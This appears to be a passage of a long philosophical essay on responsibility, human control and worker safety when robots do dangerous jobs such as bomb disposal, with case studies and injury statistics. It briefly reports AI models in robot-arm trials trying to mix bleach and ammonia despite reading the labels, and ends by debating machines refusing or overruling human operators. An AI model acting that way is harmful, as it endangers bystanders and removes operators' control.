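The philosopher John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. He focuses on tragic choices, in which every option breaks some serious obligation. The hospital bomb could be one, since cutting endangers the patient on the operating table and waiting endangers everyone. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, and others may blame them, even though they had no good option. Danaher thinks handing some of these choices to machines could spare people that burden.

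But managers would have a reason to describe ordinary failures as tragic choices. If the hospital had too few porters to move its patients in time, the decision to cut or wait would look tragic only because of an earlier staffing decision. Somebody also has to decide to leave the choice to the robot, and that person takes on some of the burden. Danaher's view therefore works best where the dilemma was unavoidable and the people who chose the robot are open about it.

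### Deciding over a life without understanding death

Danaher counts the decision-maker's anguish as a drawback, but defenders of the respect argument think the decision is acceptable partly because the person making it can feel anguish. They object to leaving a killing to a machine even if the machine would make no mistakes.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, describes an early version of the argument from Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016). Sparrow argued that lawful killing in war requires a relationship between persons, in which the attacker recognises what makes the other a legitimate target. He thinks that if a machine picks the target, in some sense nobody decides whether that person lives or dies. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the supposed difference between autonomous weapons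 and accepted ones illusory. Skerker and colleagues add that a machine better than soldiers at sparing people who surrender would in one way show its targets more respect.

They think Sparrow was right to object but had not found the reason. Their explanation begins with the permission to kill. People normally have a right not to be attacked. On this view, soldiers waive part of that right with respect to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return get a matching permission to attack them. This exchange comes with the role of soldier and requires no signed agreement.

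Only someone who can have duties can hold such a permission, because holding it includes judging when not to use it. Skerker and colleagues think this takes an understanding of the value of life, which people get from knowing that they will die and from caring about their own plans. They can't see how a machine could have this understanding, even if it followed every rule. An officer therefore can't pass the permission on to a machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's private papers may not send them to another firm. On this account, a soldier attacked by an autonomous weapon is wronged even if a human officer would have chosen the same target.

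One objection is that a machine able to follow the laws of war must already understand moral reasons. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers may break these laws because they misread the facts, react too slowly or judge badly what matters morally. A machine could comply better overall by making fewer mistakes of fact and timing, without understanding why killing is serious. Their argument doesn't require the attacker to be human, since an artificial agent that did understand this could in principle hold the permission. They don't claim to have shown that autonomous weapons are always wrong, and one of the three says he doesn't find death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

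Little of the exchange between soldiers applies to the hospital, because the patients have not enlisted and the robot isn't attacking them. But Skerker and colleagues extend the idea to civilians. They say civilians give up some protection against unintended harm, but only to people who will weigh that harm with proper reluctance. They also think residents give up certain rights to a competent police force so that it can protect everyone. On similar grounds, one might say the patients allow a bomb squad to put them at some risk, provided that the people who decide understand what they are risking.

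Even then, a person might make the relevant decision in advance. Skerker and colleagues accept that a simple weapon is only a soldier's means of killing. If the commander decides to cut as soon as the fuse reaches a certain temperature, a robot that measures the temperature and cuts is carrying out her decision. Many safety devices work like this, including automatic defibrillators. Few people would feel insulted if a device that doesn't understand death restarted their heart.

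The argument applies best when a robot has to choose between people and nobody has decided beforehand what it should do. A rescue robot in a collapsed building, for example, might be able to free only one of two trapped workers. Hutler and colleagues say that we would not expect even a well-trained rescue dog to make that kind of choice, and a robot that lacks any understanding of death is in a similar position. But insisting on a human decision has a drawback. If the robot would save more people, someone who died because of a worse human choice could also complain of disrespect. The respect argument gives a reason to want a person to decide, but it does not establish how many more deaths we should accept for that reason.

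### Meaningful human control

In the weapons debate, campaigners and diplomats have combined these concerns in the principle of meaningful human control. It requires people, not computers, to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and states broadly agreed that people should keep control of a weapon's critical functions. There was less agreement on who has to decide, and when. Some scholars think commanders can keep control by following NATO's procedures for planning attacks. Others want an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. For the bomb robot, a commander could set the cutting rules in the morning, or an operator could approve the cut just before it happens.

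Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of the principle does not require a last-minute decision. They point out that someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is involved in the process but controls very little. They take their idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a whole system of people and machines and arrive at two conditions for control.

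The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts those reasons depend on. To test this, we have to ask what the system would do if things were different. One example is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It did well on the photographs it was given, but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

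A bomb robot could fail in the same way. If its trainers always switched off the lights when they emptied a building, it might learn to treat a dark ward as an empty one. It would then pass every drill and cut the fuse during a power failure with patients still in bed. To meet the tracking condition, both of these would have to be true:

- If patients were in range, the robot would detect them and wait for as long as the team's reasons favoured waiting.
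- If the ward were empty and the team had no other reason to wait, the robot would detect that and cut.

The robot must also respond when the reasons change but its camera picture stays the same. Suppose the commander hears that the surgeon needs ten more minutes. If she can't make the robot take account of that, it fails to track her reasons, however well it sees. The models that tried to mix bleach and ammonia in the robot-arm trials failed differently. They had read the labels, which gave them a reason to stop, but they didn't act on it.

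The second condition, tracing, requires that investigators be able to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in the design or use of the system who understands the system. Philosophers often explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the time of the crash but was responsible for drinking beforehand. Similarly, the bomb commander could be responsible for a cut that was too fast to stop if she had tested the robot, understood its limits and chosen to send it in.

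An operator's presence does not guarantee this. Suppose a bomb team knows how to evacuate a hospital but has had only half a day's training with its robot, and an update last week changed how the robot identifies fuses. The manufacturer's engineers understand the robot but know nothing about evacuating hospitals. The operator can still approve or refuse a cut, but nobody understands the whole system well enough to know what she is approving.

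Neither condition requires the operator to have final authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks those of other relevant people, such as its designers or legislators. A robot that refused a panicking operator's order to cut could therefore meet both conditions, and one that obeyed every order could fail both. People who use the principle to demand a human veto need a further argument.

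The account also does not specify whose reasons are relevant. The hospital may want more time, while the police want to finish before the fuse gets worse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which values the system should follow. They add that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals.

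### The scapegoat objection and the Uber crash

A person who has authority on paper but little real control may get the blame for what the machine does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

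On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The car was therefore operating under supervised autonomy, and Herzberg was a third party.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it lost its record of where she had been heading. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system detected the danger, it waited one second before acting, because the designers wanted to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds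 before the impact. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. They gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

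The case fits Elish's description better than the idea that nobody could be held responsible, though Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, because she could have watched the road and chose not to. But Uber relied on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that usually drove itself. Vasquez had the authority to brake, but the 0.2-second warning gave her too little time to use it. The death can also be traced to the people who chose the one-second delay and removed the second crew member, none of whom faced a criminal charge.

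A bomb squad could create the same problem. Suppose the operator's job description gives her final authority, but she approves dozens of routine operations a week, the screen shows the robot's recommendation first, and her manager asks for an explanation only when she disagrees with it. If a cut kills a patient, her approval makes her the easiest person to blame. That could be worse than a responsibility gap, because she would take the punishment and her managers might avoid questions about how they set up the work.

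Supporters of human authority can reply that this is an objection to sham authority. They would give the operator enough time, information and training, and let her refuse without fearing for her job. That is a good reply where those things are possible. Where the robot has to act faster than she can think, it would be more honest to hold the people who chose the system responsible than to ask her to approve decisions she can't judge.

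### What people do when they assign blame

Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved in workplace safety* describes a psychology experiment at North Carolina State University in which 164 people read about workplace failures by teams of humans and robots. Each story emphasised the role of the worker, the robot or the surroundings, and participants divided the blame among the three. When a worker was operating the robot, they usually blamed the worker.

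Participants put more of the blame on the robot when it was autonomous and the worker was only monitoring it. Reports differ on how much. According to NC State, participants usually blamed the robot, while the trade publication ISHN reports that they blamed it almost as much as the human. Douglas Gillan, one of the researchers, wondered whether employers would want robots that could take the blame, since that might make it harder to hold employees accountable.

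Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, found that the word "robot" alone makes a difference. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents, such as a factory machine driving a metal rod into a worker's shoulder, and called the machine either an "autonomous robot" or simply a "machine". Each participant read eight accounts, four with each label, and gave ratings on seven-point scales:

| | First study (145 people) | Second study (143 people) |
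|---|---|---|
| Extra blame for the "robot" | 0.29 points | 0.35 points |
| Extra agency, such as self-control, attributed to the "robot" | 0.27 points | 0.30 points |
| Extra blame for the human safety manager when a "robot" was involved | 0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero | Not measured |

These effects are small, but the accounts differed only in the label. In a third study, participants blamed a more sophisticated military robot more than a simpler one for killing a civilian, but again placed about the same blame on the humans responsible for the robot's safe operation in both cases. So people seem able to blame a robot more without blaming the responsible person less.

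In contrast, Stuart and Kneer's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* found, in an experiment with 347 people, that the more sophisticated an AI system was, the more blame shifted from its human user to the system. The results may differ because Dawtry and Callan's manager was explicitly in charge of safety, while Stuart and Kneer asked about a user or owner. If so, assigning responsibility clearly beforehand could stop blame from shifting from users to a sophisticated robot. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both the robot's sophistication and the person's assigned duty.

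None of these experiments can show who deserves the blame. Participants read short scenarios and had nothing at stake, and many of them blamed machines that, on Sparrow's view, nobody can punish. Their answers still matter to the responsibility argument in practice, because if the public is satisfied with blaming the bomb robot, there will be less pressure to ask who bought it, who tested it and who decided to send it in.

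## The argument for taking workers out of danger

People who hold the second view in this dispute think an employer must not put a worker within reach of a deadly hazard if a machine can do the job instead. In bomb disposal, they think the decision to send a robot rather than a technician matters more than who gives the order to cut. Their case combines a moral claim about what employers owe workers with a factual claim that robots prevent injuries and deaths.

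### The principle of unnecessary risk

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted military aircraft with what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes in full. It covers cases in which one person, X, orders another person, Y, to achieve a good goal, G. Other things being equal, X must choose a means that meets these conditions:

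- It doesn't violate the demands of justice.
- It doesn't make the world worse.
- It doesn't expose Y to a potentially lethal risk, unless taking that risk helps to achieve G in some way that safer means can't.

The words "other things being equal" mean that strong enough opposing reasons can override the duty. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Strawser also holds that an armed force must replace crewed aircraft with uncrewed ones only if it can do so without a significant loss of capability.

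The condition about lethal risk is weaker than it looks, because it clearly forbids only risks that achieve nothing. During the Second World War the Japanese navy armed submarines with torpedoes that volunteers steered to their deaths, for what Olsthoorn calls a "rather minimal increase in accuracy". If a country with a just cause did the same, this condition alone would not forbid the order, because only a pilot could supply the extra accuracy. The objection would have to come from the demands of justice, or from a separate rule that the gain must be in proportion to the risk. Likewise, if a technician could judge the old fuse by touch slightly better than a robot could, the principle would not settle whether that advantage was worth risking her life.

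Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, sets out Strawser's argument in premises and remarks that a police department would likewise be wrong to send a person to defuse a bomb when it had a robot. For civil work in general, the argument would run:

1. An employer with a justified goal must minimise the risk to its workers, as long as it can do so without sacrificing some greater value.
2. Sending a robot usually reduces the risk to workers.
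3. Sending a robot usually sacrifices no greater value.
4. Therefore employers are sometimes obliged to send a robot.

Some objections to military drones don't apply to civil robots. Critics call it unfair or disrespectful to kill an enemy who can't hit back, but a robot that disposes of a bomb isn't fighting anyone. Another objection, which Jenkins considers, does carry over: drones may make attacks more common by making them politically easier. Similarly, a mining company with robots might open a seam that it would never have asked people to enter, and then need people to go in when a robot broke down. Jenkins replies that such effects have to be judged case by case and don't make the technology wrong in itself. That is fair, but it means an employer has to count the extra jobs that a robot makes possible as well as the existing jobs that it makes safer.

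The third premise is also the easiest to challenge at the hospital, because a slow robot would leave the patients beside the bomb for longer.

### Why higher pay is not enough

Hughes (2018), in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, argues that an employer usually cannot meet its duty by paying workers to take a risk instead of using a robot, even when the workers agree. He relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm someone intends, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than one they merely foresee. He extends the doctrine to the risk of harm.

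Hughes compares two deliveries up a mountain road in a storm. In one, a couple on holiday pay a courier 50% above the normal fee to bring them truffles. In the other, a clinic pays the same premium for urgent medical supplies. The truffle courier's only reason to make the drive is the premium, which the couple pay because of the danger. Hughes concludes that this courier is using danger to himself as a means of getting money, and that the couple share this intention by making the deal. The clinic's courier may want to help the patients and regard the premium only as fair compensation.

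Hughes derives from this a test for dangerous jobs that pay a premium. An employer may offer such a job only if the workers probably need the extra money for a very great good, such as their families' survival, or have a good reason besides pay to prefer it to safer jobs, such as using a skill or meeting a social need. A mine that produced gemstones only for show would fail the test if there were safer jobs in the area for people with the same skills, and Hughes says its owners should leave the gems in the ground.

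Bomb disposal passes easily, since people could choose such skilled, lifesaving work for reasons other than money. But Hughes applies the same reasoning to each safety measure as well as to the whole job. Some American tree-care companies hire contract climbers for unusually dangerous climbs at higher daily pay. Climbers on the regular staff use the same skills more safely, so only money could make anyone prefer the contract work. Hughes thinks the companies should pay for the safety measures instead of paying climbers extra to take the risk.

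He lets an employer consider the cost of a safety measure in only three situations: the workers need hazard pay to meet basic needs, the measure would make too little difference for them to care about, or the cost would put a socially necessary industry out of business. A large city's police force would struggle to justify not buying a bomb robot on any of these grounds, though a small volunteer rescue service might have a better case.

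The argument is weakest in its claim that the truffle courier intends the danger. If the storm cleared as soon as he set off, he would still deliver the truffles and collect the money, and nothing in his plan would have failed. That suggests that the drive was his means and the danger only a side effect. Hughes could answer that both sides understood the premium as payment for the danger. Even if his critics are right about the courier, Strawser's principle would still count against exposing a technician to a lethal risk that a robot could remove at no loss, whatever her motive for accepting it.

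### Removing the hazard before protecting the worker

Safety engineers reach a similar conclusion from experience with accidents. Their "hierarchy of controls" ranks protective measures by how reliably they work. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) uses five levels, most reliable first:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Replace it with something less dangerous.
3. Separate people from it with equipment or barriers.
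4. Change how people work, for example by limiting their time near it.
5. Give them protective clothing and gear.

Measures near the bottom depend on people doing the right thing every time, and leave them close to the hazard if they don't. A bomb suit is on the fifth level, and a limit on the technician's time beside the bomb is on the fourth. A robot doesn't make the bomb any less dangerous, but it lets the technician stay behind a wall, so it belongs on the third level and the rule favours it over the suit.

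In bomb disposal, the hazard remains until the job is finished, even when a robot does the work, so the robot doesn't belong on the first level, though people sometimes describe robots as eliminating danger. A robot can also create a hazard, because a heavy arm can crush the person repairing it, so a safety engineer would apply the whole list again to the robot.

### From the worker's body to the worker's decision

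Strawser, Hughes and the safety engineers all give reasons for keeping the technician away from the bomb, but she can operate the robot remotely and still decide when to cut. Their reasons justify giving that decision to the robot only if leaving it with a person would put someone at risk or leave part of the goal unmet, and giving it to the robot would avoid this.

Sometimes a robot that can work without an operator does keep a worker out of danger. Thick concrete can block a radio signal, so an operator might have to stand dangerously close to control the robot. A robot that could finish the cut alone would spare her the exposure. But a longer cable or a relay might do the same, and the principle of avoiding unnecessary risk gives no reason to prefer autonomy to either.

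Strawser did not accept the further premise for weapons, because he thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override his principle. Erich Riesen, who wrote the Blog of the APA article, thinks Strawser reached that result by counting only lethal risk. Riesen thinks commanders should also spare soldiers unnecessary psychological and moral risks, such as post-traumatic stress and the risk of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful death. A drone pilot in Nevada is safe from enemy fire but still faces both kinds of risk. Olsthoorn also notes that drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury. Riesen concludes that if an autonomous weapon could obey the laws of war as reliably as the average system with a human in control, armed forces would have strong moral reasons to use it.

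This supplies the missing premise, and Danaher's point about the guilt of tragic choices suggests that it applies to bomb disposal too. Jenkins, however, expects a remote operator to be under less pressure than someone whose own life is in danger, and to have more time to check her information. Even if the operator suffers, she probably gains a great deal from being out of range.

Riesen's main example also supports sharing the decision among several people instead of automating it. He imagines a drone strike that would kill three civilians along with three terrorists, and asks whether a single commander or a panel of eleven people should decide on it. He prefers the panel even if both are equally likely to be right, because he thinks blame gets disproportionately worse as it is concentrated on one person. A bomb squad could share the burden by having three people agree on the rules for cutting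 before the robot goes in. Automation has an advantage over a panel only when there is no time to consult one.

Riesen's argument also depends on the machine performing at least as well as the existing system. He calls this an empirical question, and the robot-arm experiments described earlier give little reason to think that current models would meet that standard in an unfamiliar setting. The duty to remove workers from danger therefore supports remote operation almost everywhere it works, but it supports handing the decision to the machine only where human control itself creates an avoidable risk.

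### Workers who accept the danger

Many people choose dangerous work, and some would object to a robot taking it from them. According to Hughes, Powell and Zwolinski hold that informed consent is enough to make dangerous work ethical. A bomb technician who has trained for years might add that the life at risk is her own and that an employer has no right to protect her from her profession.

A worker's consent is a reply to the complaint that the employer is forcing her, but it is not a reason to use her instead of a robot that would do equally well. Hughes also separates whether it is ethical to offer a job from whether the law should ban it, so his view does not commit him to stopping people from taking risks. He adds that workers are often poorly informed about the dangers of the jobs open to them, in which case their consent means less.

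Part of the technician's objection is about courage. Olsthoorn discusses a related view, which the political theorist Michael Walzer defends in a limited form, that soldiers show they are serious about sparing civilians by accepting some risk themselves. Olsthoorn answers that if a drone would endanger civilians less than a low-flying crewed aircraft, insisting on the aircraft would put both the crew and the civilians at greater risk just to prove the crew's valour. He considers restraint in using violence more essential to soldiers than physical courage. Similarly, if the bomb-disposal robot protects the patients equally well, a technician who goes in by hand only proves that she is brave.

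A better version of the objection concerns skill. Hughes accepts that using one's skills is a good reason to prefer dangerous work, and criticises omitting safety measures only when they would not interfere with using those skills. A technician could say that steering a gripper with a joystick is a different and poorer craft. She would lose something, but the loss seems too small to justify a risk of death, especially if remote operation still uses her knowledge of fuses.

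Nakajima and colleagues show how such losses can arise in waste collection. American refuse and recycling collectors have an injury rate 3.6 times the national average. NIOSH recommends trucks with a mechanical arm that lifts the bins, which prevents back injuries. But the truck needs only a driver, who sits in the cab and works a joystick. Collectors say they enjoy the variety of the job and the company of their crew, and the new truck takes away much of both. The truck may also have cameras that make the driver feel watched. An employer could keep the arm and look for other ways to give the driver company and control over the work.

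Losing the job altogether is a more serious harm. Workers may also doubt that their safety is the reason for the purchase. *Using vs. Purchasing Industrial Robots* (2024) draws on interviews with people who operate robots and people who decide to buy them. One buyer found robots financially attractive because they take no holidays and add no non-wage labour costs. One operator expected that fewer people would be needed but said "that doesn't stress me out".

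The evidence on jobs is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American areas with more industrial robots lost employment between 1990 and 2007, particularly among workers without a college degree. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that growth in business services offset the factory jobs that robots replaced. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in employment in the American areas with more robots between 2004 and 2016, and a rise among people aged 55 to 64. Even where total employment doesn't fall, a miner who loses a job may not get one of the new ones. Pasquale therefore attached fair pay and a route into other roles to his exception for dangerous jobs. These conditions don't weaken the duty to remove the worker from danger, but they affect what the employer owes the worker afterwards.

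### An untested slogan

Roboticists rarely make this argument in detail and usually rely on the phrase "dull, dirty, and dangerous" instead. Of the papers that Nakajima and colleagues reviewed, 2.7% defined the phrase and 8.7% gave specific jobs as examples, most often pilot, soldier and farmer. A source for the phrase was cited in 194 papers, or 21%, but only 15 of those citations provided a formal definition.

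The phrase also groups together problems that need different remedies. Social scientists use "dirty" for work that carries a physical, social or moral stigma, and "dull" for work that is repetitive and leaves the worker little freedom. Many people in stigmatised jobs take pride in them. Nakajima and colleagues describe women in India who walk miles to gather firewood. An outsider might call this drudgery, but some of the women value the walk as time with friends. A robot that gathered the wood for them would not obviously improve their lives.

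They propose examining several years of injury records, the stigma of the job and how much freedom it allows, and asking workers about all three. They want engineers to learn what people value in a job before automating it.

This criticism undermines many casual claims that a robot will help workers, but it weakens the case for robots in bomb disposal much less. Kneeling beside a live bomb is dangerous by any definition, and a technician's pride doesn't reduce the danger. Consulting her would still improve the decision, because she may know that the worst exposure comes when she carries equipment to the site, or that the robot often gets stuck and somebody has to fetch it. An engineer who considered only the disarming of the bomb might automate the wrong part of the job.

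### Where workers die

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,283 deaths from work injuries in 2023, or 3.5 for every 100,000 full-time workers. The rate for loggers was 98.9, about 28 times as high. Transport incidents caused almost 37% of all the deaths.

Most of these deaths happened far from industrial robots, which are used mainly in factories and are the machines economists know most about. Altindag and colleagues report that car manufacturing accounted for 81% of the new industrial robots installed in the United States between 2004 and 2016. Research on these robots can show whether automation makes factory work safer, but loggers, truck drivers and bomb technicians face different hazards and would work with different robots.

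### Factory robots and injuries

The best evidence on injuries comes from comparing places or industries that adopted robots at different speeds. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, by Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, used injury reports from American workplaces between 2005 and 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, or one standard deviation, reduced the annual injury rate by about 1.2 cases per 100 full-time workers (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.8). A 2020 version of the study put the reduction at about 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing firms, and found no effect in sectors less exposed to robots. This supports the idea that the robots caused the change, because a general improvement in safety would have reduced injuries in those sectors too.

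Among individual workers followed in Germany, an increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure reduced the physical intensity of their jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. It had no significant effect on mental health or satisfaction.

Altindag and colleagues looked at a later stage, when people apply for disability insurance. A simple comparison between areas could mislead, because a declining industry might both buy robots and wear out its workers. So they predicted which American areas would get robots from events in Europe:

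predicted increase in robots = Σ (industry's share of local jobs in 1970 × growth in its use of robots in Europe)

The prediction is high for an area that had many car workers in 1970 if European car makers later bought many robots. Local changes in America could not have caused the European purchases, so the prediction helps separate the effect of robots from other causes. Altindag and colleagues found that each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. The fall was largest among people aged 55 to 64.

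Applications are an indirect measure of harm because people also apply less when they can find or keep work, and employment in this age group rose where robots spread. The method uses 19 industries, but the car industry has so much weight that the result is based on the equivalent of about two independent industries.

Altindag and colleagues summarise research from three other countries, which makes the overall pattern easier to see:

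| Country and researchers | What they measured | Change as robots increased |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Gihleb and colleagues | Workplace injuries | Fell |
| Germany, Gihleb and colleagues | Disability | Fell |
| United States, Altindag and colleagues | Applications for disability insurance | Fell |
| Italy, Filomena and Principe | Fatal and nonfatal accidents | Fell, particularly for men in physically demanding jobs |
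| South Korea, Kim | Injury compensation claims per insured worker | Fell, most of all for permanent disability |
| Norway, Umblijs and Østbakken | Sick leave certified by a doctor | Rose |

The Korean result is useful because injured workers there receive compensation almost automatically, so claims follow injuries more closely than disability applications do. The Norwegian result is harder to fit with the others. Sick leave covers strain and illness as well as accidents, so robots might prevent crushed hands while the remaining routine work causes more sore backs.

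The evidence on deaths conflicts. Injuries and deaths both fell in Italian factories, but in official American records a 10% increase in robots is associated with 0.9% fewer nonfatal injuries per 1,000 full-time workers and 1.3% more fatal injuries per 100,000. At the 2023 national rate, a 1.3% increase would be less than 0.05 deaths per 100,000 workers, which is hard to separate from chance or from other changes in the same industries. Still, a machine that prevents injuries may not prevent deaths in the same proportion, because the two often have different causes.

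These robots repeat programmed sequences, so their safety record supports taking people out of heavy, repetitive work. That record is not evidence of how safe a robot would be if it had to judge whether a ward is empty.

### Warehouse robots and the pace of work

In one common warehouse system, wheeled robots carry shelves of goods to a worker, who stands in one place and picks out items. The worker walks less and climbs fewer ladders, but repeats the same reach more often and may have to keep up with the machines.

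*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study of Amazon's warehouses by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, found about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones in warehouses with robots. Whether the total rises depends on the mix of injuries. A warehouse with ten of each kind would go from 20 injuries to about 24, but most people would probably still call it safer because severe injuries would fall from ten to six. If it began with ten severe injuries and 200 minor ones, it would have four fewer severe injuries but 154 more minor ones, and it would be much less clear whether it was safer.

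Journalists at Reveal had earlier found that between 2016 and 2019 the rate of serious injuries was about 50% higher in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones. They counted injuries that led to time off or lighter duties, including many that a stricter definition of "severe" would exclude. Amazon may also have put robots in its busiest buildings. Burtch and colleagues compared warehouses before and after the robots arrived, which deals with that problem better than comparing different buildings, so their findings deserve more weight.

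If the pace of work causes the minor injuries, the robot's degree of autonomy may matter less than the manager's target for items per hour. A warehouse could keep the robots and lower the target, which would also test whether pace is the cause.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Driverless haul trucks are closer to the robots in this dispute. They steer themselves around an open-pit mine while staff supervise from a control room. Drivers no longer sit in the cab, where a rollover or collision could injure them.

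In 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto announced that its driverless trucks had moved a billion tonnes of material with no injuries attributed to them since 2008. That record is impressive, but it comes from the company and lacks a comparison with the injury rate per million hours for trucks with drivers on the same roads. "Attributed to" could also exclude injuries that the trucks did not directly cause, such as those among mechanics.

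At mines with driverless trucks, people still work in the pit, driving graders, water carts and pickup trucks. In 2014 a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver collided at a mine in Western Australia. A truck driver who sees a water cart slow down may guess what its driver will do next, while a driverless truck relies on its sensors and a map of planned routes. Mines reduce the risk by keeping people out of the automated zone. If injuries then fall, part of the reduction may be due to this separation, which could also have protected people from ordinary trucks.

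### Bomb robots and radiation doses

The machines that most clearly protect people from death are remotely operated. According to Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* (2012), the US-led forces in the Middle East went from 150 ground robots in 2004 to between 6,000 and 12,000. They used many to search cars and prod suspicious packages when roadside bombs were the most common cause of death among allied soldiers. Sharkey writes that robots saved many soldiers' lives.

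Bomb disposal robots have very plausibly saved technicians' lives, but the number is hard to estimate. A robot destroyed by a bomb has not necessarily saved a technician, who might otherwise have worn a protective suit or used a rope or an explosive charge from a distance. Without robots, armies might also have left some packages alone.

Nuclear clean-up allows a more exact calculation, because instruments can measure the hazard. The dose that a robot saves is roughly

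dose avoided = (dose rate × time × number of people replaced) − dose to the robot's crew

In April 2011, operators sent two tracked robots into the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO, the plant's owner, reported readings of up to 57 millisieverts per hour in one building. At that rate, a person would have reached Japan's raised limit for emergency workers there, 250 millisieverts, in under four and a half hours. Two people surveying at that rate for an hour would have received a combined 114 millisieverts. If the crew received a combined 10 millisieverts while carrying the robots to the door and cleaning them afterwards, using the robots would have reduced the workers' combined dose by 104 millisieverts.

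The formula can exaggerate the benefit. Without a robot, managers might have ordered a ten-minute survey or none at all, which would make the real saving much smaller. The saving can also be negative if a robot breaks down and people go in to fetch it. When the cable of another robot, Quince, failed in one of the Fukushima buildings later that year, the operators rightly left the robot there for their own safety.

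Human operators decided where the robots went at Fukushima, and armies used their bomb-disposal robots in the same way. The clearest reductions in the risk of death therefore came while people still made the decisions. More autonomy could protect workers further if it let a robot free itself after losing its signal, because nobody would have to choose between abandoning it and going in to retrieve it.

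### Harm to the people who stay

Robots rarely remove everyone from danger. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* points out that they change which tasks people do, which may change the risks workers face. Someone still has to repair the robot, often inside the fence that keeps others away from it. In Norway, the extra sick leave included injuries among technical maintenance staff.

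Larry Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, searched official records for deaths in the United States that involved robots and found 41 between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and in most cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many of those workers were doing maintenance. Forty-one deaths in 26 years is a small number when more than 5,000 workers in the country die from injuries each year, but the total will have missed deaths whose records did not mention a robot. Mobile robots were also much rarer then than now.

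Because of these accidents, the ordinary safety rules should apply to the robot. A mechanic should be able to cut its power and lock the switch so that nobody can restart it. She needs final authority over whether the robot moves while she is inside the fence, even if it makes every other decision. The duty to protect workers therefore sometimes supports human authority.

Other harms affect people who have left the job or never had it. Gihleb and colleagues found more drug- or alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems in American areas with more robots, although Altindag and colleagues note that the study found no meaningful effect on suicide. Di Giacomo and Lerch found that some workers displaced by robots ended up on disability benefits. Workplace injury records would not include harm to these workers after they lost their jobs.

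### Records that could settle the question

Existing statistics usually record the job and the injury but not how a person was controlling the robot. Better records would show, for every task, how many hours people spent within reach of the hazard and whether they worked by hand, operated a robot remotely or supervised an autonomous one. They would also list injuries to mechanics, contractors and third parties by severity, and record how much work was completed, so that a robot would not look safe merely because it did less.

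A company with many sites could introduce robots in a random order and compare the sites that have them with those still waiting. To test whether handing decisions to the robot protects workers, it would have to compare remote operation with supervised autonomy using the same robot. The operator is out of the hazard's reach in both, so any difference in worker safety would come mainly from factors such as breakdowns, recovery trips and how close the operator has to stand.

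Deaths are too rare to be the only measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two yearly death rates, *r*₁ and *r*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group would need roughly this many worker-years:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

Even in logging, where 98.9 of every 100,000 workers die on the job each year, proving that robots had halved the deaths would take nearly 48,000 worker-years of data with robots and as many without. A bomb squad has only a few dozen members, so it would have to rely on near misses, injuries and hours of exposure, pooled with other squads' records over many years. Hours of exposure are the easiest to collect, but they measure only how long people were near the bomb. The squad would still have to record how the robot affected the people around it.

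## When a machine should be able to overrule a person

A technician who steers a bomb-disposal robot from a safe place may still make a bad decision about when to cut, or make it too late. Supporters of the third view think a machine should sometimes be able to act without her approval, or refuse her order, if that would prevent a death.

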